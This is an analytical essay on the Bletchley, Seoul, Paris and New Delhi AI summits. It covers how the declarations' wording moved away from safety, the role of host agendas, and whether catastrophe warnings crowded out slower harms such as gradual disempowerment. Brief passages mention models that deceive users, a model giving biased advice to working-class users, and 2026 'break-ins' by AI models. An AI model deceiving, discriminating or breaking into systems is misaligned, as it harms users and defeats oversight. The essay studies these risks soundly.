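The texts vary in length, so the table shows how often each group of words appears per 1,000 words. It leaves out titles and lists of signatories, and counts related forms together, such as "risk" and "risk-based". "Work" counts only where it means employment. The Seoul figures are for the leaders' text in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024). The New Delhi figures are for the official text in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The Paris figures are for the draft of 30 January 2025 in Transformer's *Leaked*. That draft is almost identical to the final statement.

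| | Bletchley | Seoul | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 1,135 | 682 | 792 | 916 |
| Risk | 15.9 | 5.9 | 1.3 | 0 |
| Safe, safety | 13.2 | 17.6 | 7.6 | 0 |
| Secure, security | 1.8 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 4.4 |
| Innovation, innovative | 1.8 | 7.3 | 3.8 | 5.5 |
| Inclusive, inclusivity | 5.3 | 7.3 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Jobs, labour, workforce | 0.9 | 0 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
| Energy | 0.9 | 0 | 5.1 | 3.3 |

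The New Delhi summit declaration never uses "risk" or "safety", as the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) pointed out after the summit. It doesn't use "safe" either. All three words were already absent from the draft that the Council of the EU circulated on 10 February.

The omission was probably deliberate. At Bletchley, governments agreed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they agreed that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". The New Delhi sentence looks like an edited version of the Bletchley one, with the references to risks and urgency removed.

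Other figures in the table are easier to misread. Safety words are more frequent in the Seoul text than in the Bletchley text, but of the 12 in the Seoul text, four are in titles, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, five are in the summit's slogan of safety, innovation and inclusivity, and only three are elsewhere. Every use of "innovation" and "inclusive" in the Seoul text also comes from the slogan.

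The choice of documents can matter even more. *India AI Impact Summit 2026*, on Sunil Abraham's website, gives 82 uses of "safe" or "safety" for Bletchley, 38 for Seoul and 6 for Paris, and reports an 84 per cent fall between Seoul and Paris. But the Bletchley Declaration contains only 15 such words, so the totals for the first two summits must include other documents. In the leaders' texts alone, the rate of these words still fell by 57 per cent between Seoul and Paris.

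In texts this short, one extra mention changes the rate by about one per 1,000 words, so only large differences mean much. A count of zero also doesn't prove that governments had lost interest in a subject. The New Delhi text never uses the word "inclusive", but it uses "access" seven times, and India ran a working group on safe AI. Some matches are irrelevant, since one of Bletchley's two references to security is about food. At best, the counts show what governments were willing to sign together, which can differ from what they discussed.

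### Events, hosts and great powers

The next table applies the four tests to the event with the best claim to have shaped each summit.

| Summit | Leading event | Timing | Host's earlier plans | Result of the four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Before the scope was set, but after Sunak met the company heads | To lead AI diplomacy, with little on catastrophic risk until that spring | Passes for the scope, though concern was already growing; doubtful for the decision to hold a summit |
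| Seoul | Election and celebrity deepfakes, January 2024 | Before the April announcement | Bletchley follow-up, innovation and inclusivity | Passes on timing; weak on citation and match; earlier plans explain the agenda |
| Paris | DeepSeek's R1, January 2025 | Months after the five tracks were set | The French commission's proposals of March 2024 | Fails all four for the agenda; passes on timing and citation for the tone |
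| New Delhi | Grok images, from December 2025 | After the working groups were set | Access, skills and growth, set out by Modi in Paris | Fails on timing; weak on citation; earlier plans explain most of the match |

Only Bletchley has a candidate focusing event that fits the summit text reasonably well. But that candidate was a planned statement by experts, which Birkland's definition of a focusing event excludes.

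Events therefore help most in explaining why the series began. The warnings of spring 2023 gave Britain a subject for a summit and made one seem urgent, although the government already wanted a leading role in AI diplomacy. After Bletchley, hosts came forward for their own reasons and didn't need an event to prompt them.

The scope of the summit texts followed the hosts' plans more closely than anything else. In a note to other EU countries dated 26 November 2024, France listed three possible main deliverables for the Paris summit: a platform to help countries build AI capacity, more environmentally sustainable AI, and clearer global governance. All three have counterparts in the statement governments endorsed in February. The list, written two months before R1 came out and Donald Trump took office, did not include safety. Trump had won the election three weeks before the note, but outside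 groups had been working on the summit's five tracks since June.

India also changed the subject deliberately, according to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, shifting from risk towards questions that mattered to its own development, including access, economic growth and digital sovereignty.

Great-power politics explains the final wording better than the scope. A draft closing statement for Paris was circulating by 13 December 2024. Hersey (2024) reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* that organisers expected to create a new global forum to which the network of safety institutes would contribute. An early draft also committed governments to "clear monitoring" of the companies' safety promises. Hersey (2025) reported in *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind* that governments only noted those promises in the final statement,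 which no longer mentioned the institutes' network.

By 30 January, the draft contained the weaker sentence about the companies' promises. EU officials discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Commission submitted the final version on 4 February, according to the Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025). By then the drafts had also become less ambitious on human rights, job protections and the environment, as Hersey (2025) reported in *Expectations for Paris AI summit agreement further reduced, draft documents show*. Some of this bargaining coincided with the start of the Trump administration, so American pressure, or an attempt to anticipate it, is a plausible cause.

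R1 came out in the same period, but there is no obvious reason why a cheap Chinese model would make governments less willing to monitor safety promises. The host's own views are a stronger explanation. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot, who was in charge of the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". If the organisers made these cuts to win American support, they failed, since both the United States and Britain refused to sign. Before the summit, Herbie Bradley, who had worked at the British safety institute, told Transformer that signing such a text would not be in the new American administration's interests and that Britain should consider refusing too.

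India's working groups on "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" met under those names in December 2025 and January 2026, but in the 10 February draft of the New Delhi text, the corresponding headings were "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". India had chosen the original names, so its own preferences do not easily explain the change. Recent events do not explain it either, since the Grok and Moltbook episodes were reasons to keep the word "safe".

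The new headings fit American preferences. In Paris, JD Vance had refused to talk about AI safety, and many people there believed his government disliked language about inclusion. But there is no direct evidence that Washington asked for the changes, and Britain had already replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its own institute.

The American signature in New Delhi also shows what sort of text the administration could accept. The New Delhi Declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times, while neither the Bletchley nor the Seoul leaders' text uses it. On the Friday of the summit, Michael Kratsios, the head of the US delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The next day, the United States was among the signatories, according to the Oman Observer. India's government said it had delayed the declaration's release by a day to collect as many signatures as possible.

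The summit announcements followed the news more closely than the declarations did, but the most important news was about investment. According to CEPA, the Paris summit became a contest over who could pay for computing power. Macron had presented the French pledges as a match for Stargate, although many of the projects behind them probably predated Stargate. Great-power competition and the hosts' industrial policies therefore explain the announcements better than any AI incident does.

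These explanations overlap. India had a national interest in offering an alternative to the United States and China, but the rivalry between those two countries made such an alternative attractive. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) traces the character of the Paris summit to the turbulent start of Trump's second term, and that of the New Delhi summit to the idea that "middle powers" could form a third bloc. An American election also happens on a particular date, but it does not reveal a harm, so in Kingdon's framework it belongs to the politics stream and is not a focusing event.

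The same overlap makes it hard to tell how much American politics accelerated the move away from safety after 2024. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), a study of how AI executives talk about their technology, attributes the shift towards action and innovation to technological, commercial and political forces together. It identifies Seoul as an early sign of the shift, which fits the sharp fall in the use of "risk" there.

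### A series with little memory

Each host could change so much partly because of how the series is organised. The Global Network Initiative blames poor continuity between hosts on the lack of a secretariat and a governing framework. The countries that took turns chairing the European Council until 2009 inherited unfinished business and were expected to be neutral, but AI summit hosts have neither constraint.

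Ministers at Seoul had planned to work out risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but the Paris draft does not mention them. The summit's programme also left out follow-up from the companies that had promised to publish safety frameworks by then, according to RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*. France had little interest in pursuing either matter, and the summits had no permanent staff to keep them on the programme.

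Shared hosting may explain some of the continuity between summits. Britain helped to run the Seoul summit, which kept much of Bletchley's work on safety. India co-chaired the Paris summit, and its own summit continued the theme of wider access to AI. The agenda changed most sharply between Seoul and Paris, which had no host in common. Three handovers are too few to establish that shared hosting caused the continuity, and France would probably have wanted a different agenda even with a shared host.

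The record shows that hosts redirected the summits, but it does not show the same for events. Recent events hardly changed the agendas at Seoul, Paris or New Delhi, because hosts had filled them with their own plans months earlier. Weak organisation and little continuity between summits should make the series easy for either to redirect, but they do not determine which direction a summit will take.

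Lucia Velasco and 29 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, proposed a remedy in January 2025 in the Oxford Martin School's first memo on the future of the series. They proposed splitting each summit into two tracks. The core track would cover the governance of advanced AI, meaning systems at least as capable as the most powerful of the day. It might include 15 countries and the EU, with the leading AI companies as members or observers. The wider track would cover how AI can serve the public interest, and the host would choose its agenda and invite more countries.

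A small team would stay on between summits to keep records and track commitments. The previous, current and next hosts would work together under a multi-year plan. Countries in the core track would choose each host two years ahead from competing bids, with the role rotating between regions. Officials and technical experts would also meet between the annual summits. Under this system, a group of governments would have been responsible for the Seoul thresholds, whatever France wanted to discuss.

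Velasco and her co-authors acknowledged much of the case against their plan. Leaders put effort into a summit partly because they can shape it to suit their own country, and that effort helped secure commitments at Bletchley and Seoul. A host with less freedom might care less about the result. A full secretariat would also cost money and could become rigid, so they recommended a small team that could grow. They thought continued political will would matter more than any particular design.

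Membership of the core track would be harder to settle. The memo suggests criteria such as a country's AI capabilities, its regulations and its authority over leading developers. Its list of possible members includes no African or Latin American country. A small group might agree more easily, but people elsewhere would face the dangers it discussed without having chosen its members. The memo also acknowledges that a separate track for advanced AI could divide the subject artificially, since a topic such as the effect of advanced AI on jobs could belong in either track.

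A secretariat also could not have made the United States discuss safety in Paris. It could have reminded governments of their promises, but the American and British delegations would still have been free to refuse. The two-track plan looks more useful for preserving technical work between summits than for overcoming a major power's opposition. A July 2026 update from the Oxford Martin School repeated the main proposals.

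Chatham House proposes that smaller meetings develop solutions before the large summits take them up. Scientist-led bodies, such as the one behind the International AI Safety Report, could build trust between rival countries, and consensus-building states such as Singapore, Brazil or Switzerland could then promote the results. This approach avoids the need to agree on a permanent core group, but Chatham House warns that small meetings can reproduce existing inequalities of power.

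### Lost focus or a fairer agenda

Many people who work on AI safety think the summits have abandoned their purpose. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, told Transformer that the Paris draft was a "wasted opportunity" to build on Bletchley and Seoul. In *Has Big Tech hijacked the AI summits?*, Nadesalingam complains that the meetings have come to resemble trade fairs. He writes that the New Delhi summit drew about 150 academics and many hundreds of people from industry, who dominated the more prominent platforms.

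The best argument for this view is that other organisations already deal with development, skills and digital access, while the summits were the main place where governments discussed the most capable AI systems. A summit that covers everything loses that advantage. Governments also discussed the most severe risks less while AI was becoming more capable and the evidence for those risks was growing.

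Others think the agenda improved. eTrade for all called the Paris summit a success that clarified the debate and moved it beyond Bletchley's focus on risk. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* credits New Delhi with challenging the narrow agendas of earlier summits and treating AI as a way to reduce digital divides. On this view, Bletchley's priorities were those of a few rich countries.

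More than three times as many countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration as signed at Bletchley, which gives the second view some support, though more signatures do not necessarily mean more influence. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, welcomed New Delhi as the first of the summits open to people without an invitation. But Nelson also pointed out that civil society groups were missing from the main discussions on the day the technology executives attended, and that the dates clashed with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

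A fairer agenda should also have led to firmer action on the subjects it added. In Paris, governments agreed to study AI's effects on energy and jobs through observatories, which Transformer criticized as too little even for harms that already existed. In New Delhi, they "took note" of most of the projects on access, skills and infrastructure, all of which were voluntary. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the event as more of a trade show than a policy conference. The summits did lose a distinctive subject, as the critics say, though the defenders are right that the new subjects matter to more countries. So far, however, governments have done more to recognize those countries' priorities than to commit to acting on them.

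## Evidence on whether events crowd out slower risks

Many campaigners think that warnings of catastrophe have taken attention away from harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, inequality and the growing power of a few companies. The full claim is that leaders have limited attention, and that events direct it towards sudden, visible dangers and away from gradual harms.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* argues that a whole society can become preoccupied with one subject, because people and institutions have finite attention and people take cues from each other about where to direct it. But attention to one AI risk need not come at the expense of another. A minister who starts worrying about an AI catastrophe might spend less time on fisheries, or might become more interested in AI's other effects.

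*Crowding out* happens only if one issue's gain in attention causes another's loss. Attention to two issues can also change for separate reasons or because of a shared cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this point about the argument that talk of extinction has distracted people from AI's present harms by increasing hype and investment in AI. The release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction.

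Nearly all the available evidence concerns warnings of catastrophe rather than accidents, because warnings did the most to shape the Bletchley agenda. Most of it is about whether those warnings drew attention away from present harms, which are not always structural. Structural risks seldom involve a specific date, decision or institution to blame, whereas an unfair loan rejection by a bank's algorithm has all three, and enough such cases can become a scandal.

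### A harm that never makes the news

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed account of a slow catastrophe. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people to do the work. If AI can do most work better and more cheaply, that need disappears. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't, and the winners can use their profits to influence politics and culture, which makes the process harder to stop.

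Suppose workers in one country receive 60 per cent of national income, roughly the American share for over a century according to Kulveit and colleagues. Suppose also that AI then reduces that share by half a percentage point a year while the economy grows by 3 per cent a year.

| Year | National income | Workers' share | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60% | 60 |
| 20 | 181 | 50% | 90 |
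| 40 | 326 | 40% | 130 |

Workers' total income rises by about 2 per cent a year and more than doubles over the forty years. There is no recession or wave of redundancies, and every AI system works as its makers intended. But if the government taxes all income at the same rate, work provides 60 per cent of income tax revenue at the start and only 40 per cent at the end. Work's share falls below half just after year 20, and probably few people notice. From then on, the government depends more on the owners of capital, including AI, than on its working citizens, and has less reason to listen to those citizens.

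Kulveit and colleagues call this kind of change *relative disempowerment* and think prosperity could hide it. In their more extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

The argument depends on AI replacing people in nearly all mental work. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. If that pattern continues, workers' share of income need not fall. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies another assumption in this literature, that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose influence. This assumption is a problem for versions of the argument in which AI also weakens political and economic institutions, since companies need working courts, power grids and supply chains to keep building better AI.

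*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political effects of existing AI could make other existential risks worse. If so, governments that neglect these slower harms may be less able to cope with a sudden disaster.

Experts do take the gradual risks seriously. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave each of five risks a more than 10 per cent chance of catastrophic results by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. Three of the five usually develop gradually: environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. The other two were dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. However, the study counted a loss of $100 billion as catastrophic, about a tenth of one per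 cent of the world's annual output. Widespread unemployment could easily cost that much without resembling the disasters that governments discussed at Bletchley.

### The dispute over Bletchley's scope

Two days before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Amnesty International and several trade union federations, sent Rishi Sunak an open letter. *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) quotes their complaint that the summit concentrated on remote risks while algorithms were already getting people fired and unfairly profiling loan applicants. They also objected that "a handful of big tech companies capture even more power and influence". In *Global UK artificial intelligence summit must not ignore severe rights harms* (2023), Amnesty International also warned against letting "speculative discourses" lead the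 summit at the expense of people AI was already harming.

The political side of the objection is closer to structural risk. Gina Neff, who ran a technology and democracy centre at Cambridge, feared that AI companies would become the monopolies of the future. In Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit*, she called power and the distribution of AI's benefits "questions that aren't on the table at the summit". Ben Brooks of Stability AI also thought the possible collapse of competition got too little attention, although his company had an obvious interest in limiting its larger rivals. The government knew about these risks. Its discussion paper, published the day Neff and Brooks spoke, listed concentrated market power and disruption to jobs.

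The organisers had already said that other international bodies and national governments could best handle wider social risks. In its summary as chair of the summit, the UK government pointed to a Council of Europe treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and to G7 projects on disinformation and elections. These covered some of the critics' concerns, but neither was mainly about who owns AI or what happens to people's jobs. Leaving wider risks to other bodies therefore addressed the complaint about rights better than the one about economic power.

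Delegates also discussed social risks at Bletchley itself, in one of the four roundtables on risks. Its chair, Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, reported that frontier AI already posed "an existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) includes her summary and a warning from the scientists' roundtable about the concentration of power seen with the internet.

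A week after the summit, two organisers defended its scope before Parliament's Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023) records that Emran Mian, a senior official, thought the press had "massively oversold" the split between people worried about present risks and people worried about existential ones. Matt Clifford described a demonstration for delegates in which an AI model gave less ambitious advice when it had clues that the user was working class. But he acknowledged that the summit had left large questions open, including whether unequal economic effects counted as a safety issue and whether so few companies should control the most powerful models.

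Both men had helped to organise the summit and had good reason to defend it, but the published summaries support their claim that delegates discussed the slower risks. The results favoured frontier safety, which gained testing plans, a scientific report and a British safety institute. The clearest result on inequality was an £80 million programme to support AI for development in Africa, which Britain announced with Canada, the United States, the Gates Foundation and others. There was no comparable project on market power or jobs.

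An uneven result does not prove that the warnings of catastrophe crowded out slower risks. The British government's white paper of March 2023 emphasised innovation, which suggests that without the warnings it might have held a summit about AI and economic growth, or none at all. Critics assume that the summit would otherwise have given more time to work and corporate power, but the warnings probably did more to displace an event about trade than one about inequality.

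### Experiments on public concern

The best test of whether one worry displaces another is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third.

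Hoes and Gilardi divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines and opening passages on a single topic, either existential risks from AI, its immediate risks or its benefits. The fourth, a control group, read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated various outcomes, including immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses.

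The table shows how reading headlines about existential risk changed the average rating. If the headlines distracted people from immediate harms, the changes in the last seven rows should be negative. The adjusted *p*-value is the probability of seeing at least as large a change if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the number of tests. A value below 0.05 is usually considered statistically significant.

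| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
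| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. If none of them were true, a 5 per cent significance threshold would still produce three or four false positives on average.

Only one of the seven results on immediate harm suggests distraction. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk thought that immediate harms would have less impact, but the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The effect did not appear in the larger third study, but that study included only Americans and asked them to rate every statement, while the second also included Britons and asked each person to rate one statement of each kind. A small effect on some people therefore remains possible.

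In all groups of the third study, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* borrows its terms from economics. Two goods are substitutes if people who consume more of one tend to consume less of the other, as with tea and coffee, and complements if they tend to consume more of both, as with tea and milk. In the first study, the existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing both kinds of harm, as one would expect if the worries were complements.

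The experiments are weaker evidence about summits, because participants could give every risk ten out of ten, whereas a host with eight roundtables cannot add one on jobs without dropping another or extending the day. They also tested the effect of reading five short items, not months of news and lobbying. Hoes was suitably cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks did not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

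The third study was partly an attempt by the same researchers to replicate the first two, and no outside team appears to have replicated the work. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, cites the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves the question open for institutions, funding and regulation. It contrasts them with the argument of Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both could be true, since the public might stay worried about jobs while officials assign their best staff to the threat of biological weapons.

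### Policy, money and searches

The American executive order on AI of October 2023 is evidence that warnings of extinction did not push other subjects out of policy. Officials prepared it while the warnings were still prominent, but it dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as setting rules for the most advanced models.

Funders also continued to support work on AI's present harms. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. On the first day of the Bletchley summit, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms.

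People searched Google for algorithmic bias, AI ethics and copyright more often after the warnings of spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's launch and those warnings, but searched less often for lethal autonomous weapons. Copyright may be a partial exception to the increase, because people tended to search for it slightly less when interest in existential risk was high, after adjusting for overall interest in AI. But search data cannot establish causation, and none of these topics is a good measure of concern about structural risk.

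These figures rule out a collapse in attention to present harms, but not a smaller loss. Interest in AI was growing so fast that many subjects could gain attention at once, and present harms might have gained even more without the warnings.

Governments may neglect slow risks, such as social harms, mainly because they prioritize economic growth rather than because they focus on catastrophe. The American federal documents that Schiff studied already put innovation ahead of ethics years before the extinction statement.

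### What Paris and New Delhi add

As AI incidents accumulated, governments at the Paris and New Delhi summits gave more space to jobs, energy and access to AI, and less to frontier safety. This counts against the claim that dramatic dangers reliably displace slower concerns such as work and inequality. No accident prompted the change, and Britain had not expected it. Clifford told the parliamentary committee that South Korea and France had agreed to host on the understanding that these would be AI safety summits.

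Safety may have declined at the Paris and New Delhi summits for reasons other than the rise of inclusion as a subject. The French organisers had their own doubts about catastrophic risk, and the Trump administration did not want to discuss safety, so the decline need not be a case of crowding out in reverse. The two summits do show that a slow problem can reach the agenda without an event if the host wants to discuss it.

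Statistics on persistent inequalities helped make the case for access to AI. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) reports that 37 per cent of people in Africa are online, compared with 67 per cent worldwide, and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. In July 2024, the African Union's Executive Council endorsed an AI strategy that treats structural risks as a separate category, covering unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI.

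Including a subject in a declaration is much easier than acting on it. The Paris signatories wanted less market concentration, but the summit's most prominent announcements were investments in computing, many by very large companies. Such spending can improve access in lower-income countries, but it can also make them more dependent on a few foreign suppliers. Okolo and Raji warn about that dependence, one of the structural risks that access policy should reduce.

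Governments have not done very well on frontier safety either, since most of the companies at Seoul missed their own deadline. But the early summits led to institutes whose staff test models. The summits have produced no similar effort on structural risk, such as competition authorities from several countries investigating AI companies together, or finance ministries planning for a fall in revenue from taxes on wages.

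### Loss of control can also be slow

People could lose control of AI without any machine rebelling, so the usual contrast between loss of control and structural risk is misleading. At Bletchley, participants in the roundtable on loss of control noted that people should not hand some decisions to AI and that societies needed to avoid relying on it too much. Clifford described a similar danger to the parliamentary committee, in which AI systems control more and more of society and the economy. The organisers had therefore chosen a subject that included a slow risk, although the remedies they proposed mostly suited sudden ones.

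The main remedy was to test each powerful model before release. Testers can check whether a model deceives its users or helps someone make a weapon. But in the example of the falling wage share, every model could pass these tests, because the harm comes from what millions of organisations do with well-behaved models. Kulveit and colleagues likewise argue that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions would not be enough.

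Events may therefore affect which parts of a single issue get attention. The break-ins by Anthropic's models in 2026, for instance, gave officials a reason to discuss safer testing, but no particular reason to ask how many decisions their own departments had handed to AI. Delegates at a future summit could spend a whole day on loss of control and still ignore gradual loss of control. This is the most plausible form of crowding out, but nobody has measured it.

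### Indicators and the International AI Safety Report

Indicators are the other main way Kingdon says issues reach an agenda. The summit series has produced one possible source of them, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The report mainly aims to give governments a shared understanding of what advanced AI can do and what risks it poses, and it does not recommend policies.

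The report has grown since *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which drew on 75 experts. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. An annual report could not keep up with the field, so the organisers added shorter Key Updates on 15 October and 25 November 2025, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The November update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio and 68 co-authors, 2025), covered technical safeguards and risk management. More than 100 experts contributed to the second full edition, published on 3 February 2026.

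The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, concentrates on risks that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. It leaves out bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition covered. It keeps two "systemic" risks, the effects of AI on labour markets and on human autonomy. In a foreword, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw lists concentration of power among the report's subjects, but the report has no chapter on it.

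Bengio and colleagues say they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new UN scientific panel on AI. British officials had defended Bletchley's scope similarly, but this time the other body did take up the omitted subjects. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reported on 1 July that the panel had covered seven areas, including the economy, the environment, human rights and democracy. Bengio also co-chairs that panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel published its findings just before the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. International scientific work on the slower risks has therefore continued, though it has partly moved from the summits to the UN.

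The 2026 edition's findings on jobs are too mixed to force anyone to act, and a government could cite them equally well to justify acting or waiting. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 examines AI capabilities risks and safeguards* summarises evidence of less demand for writing and translation, more demand for skills such as machine learning, and no significant effect on total employment. Junior workers in jobs such as programming and customer service may be affected to some extent.

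Bengio and colleagues call this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may commit themselves to policies that don't work, but those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The dilemma is especially difficult with slow risks because there may never be a moment when the evidence becomes conclusive. In the example above, the workers' share falls by only half a point a year, so for several years economists could easily mistake the decline for an ordinary fluctuation.

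The summits have made limited use of the report. Ministers discussed the interim edition at Seoul, but in Paris the organisers put the first full edition in a back room. Before New Delhi, the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote in his foreword that the summit would showcase the second edition. The New Delhi Declaration does not name the report or use the word "safety".

Timing may be part of the problem. The second edition appeared months after India had set up its working groups, so it had little chance of changing the agenda, as would an event that happened that late.

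### Possible remedies

The organisers could publish the full report earlier, nine or ten months before each summit, so that the host could read it before settling the scope. A short update nearer the opening could cover recent developments. This would take few resources, but it would only help if the host was willing to use the findings.

Standing agenda items would protect slow risks from changes in the news. The European Council regularly discusses the economy whether or not there is a crisis, and AI summits could review jobs and market power in the same way. But standing items can become routine, and delegates may repeat the previous year's statement. The choice of items also matters, because the two-track reform that Velasco and her co-authors proposed could protect frontier safety but leave many structural risks dependent on the host, unless the core track explicitly included the gradual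 effects of advanced AI.

Regular indicators would be more useful if governments agreed in advance how to respond to them. AI companies already use "if-then" commitments, in which a dangerous test result triggers a particular safeguard. Governments could similarly agree, for example, to hold a special meeting and fund retraining if employment among young people in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 10 per cent behind employment in other occupations for two years. A gradual change would be easier for journalists to report if it crossed a threshold on a particular date, and ministers would find it harder to postpone a response. Economists would still disagree about how much of the fall was due to AI, and governments might choose a threshold they never expected to reach.

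People who prepare proposals in advance can use events to draw attention to slower risks. Swiss officials used American export controls in this way to highlight their country's dependence on foreign AI. Someone who came to New Delhi with a detailed plan for workers in outsourced services could have used the February 2026 fall in Indian technology shares to draw attention to jobs. Campaigners on slower risks don't always have to compete with events, because they can prepare for the ones most likely to expose those risks, such as a large company's sudden redundancies or the failure of an AI supplier on which many hospitals depend.

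Preparation is easiest for risks with familiar remedies, such as competition law for market power. It is much harder for gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping it, so even a host who put the subject first on the programme would have little to ask other governments to sign. The researchers suggest studying how to measure the loss of human influence, a modest request that a summit could grant without waiting for an event.
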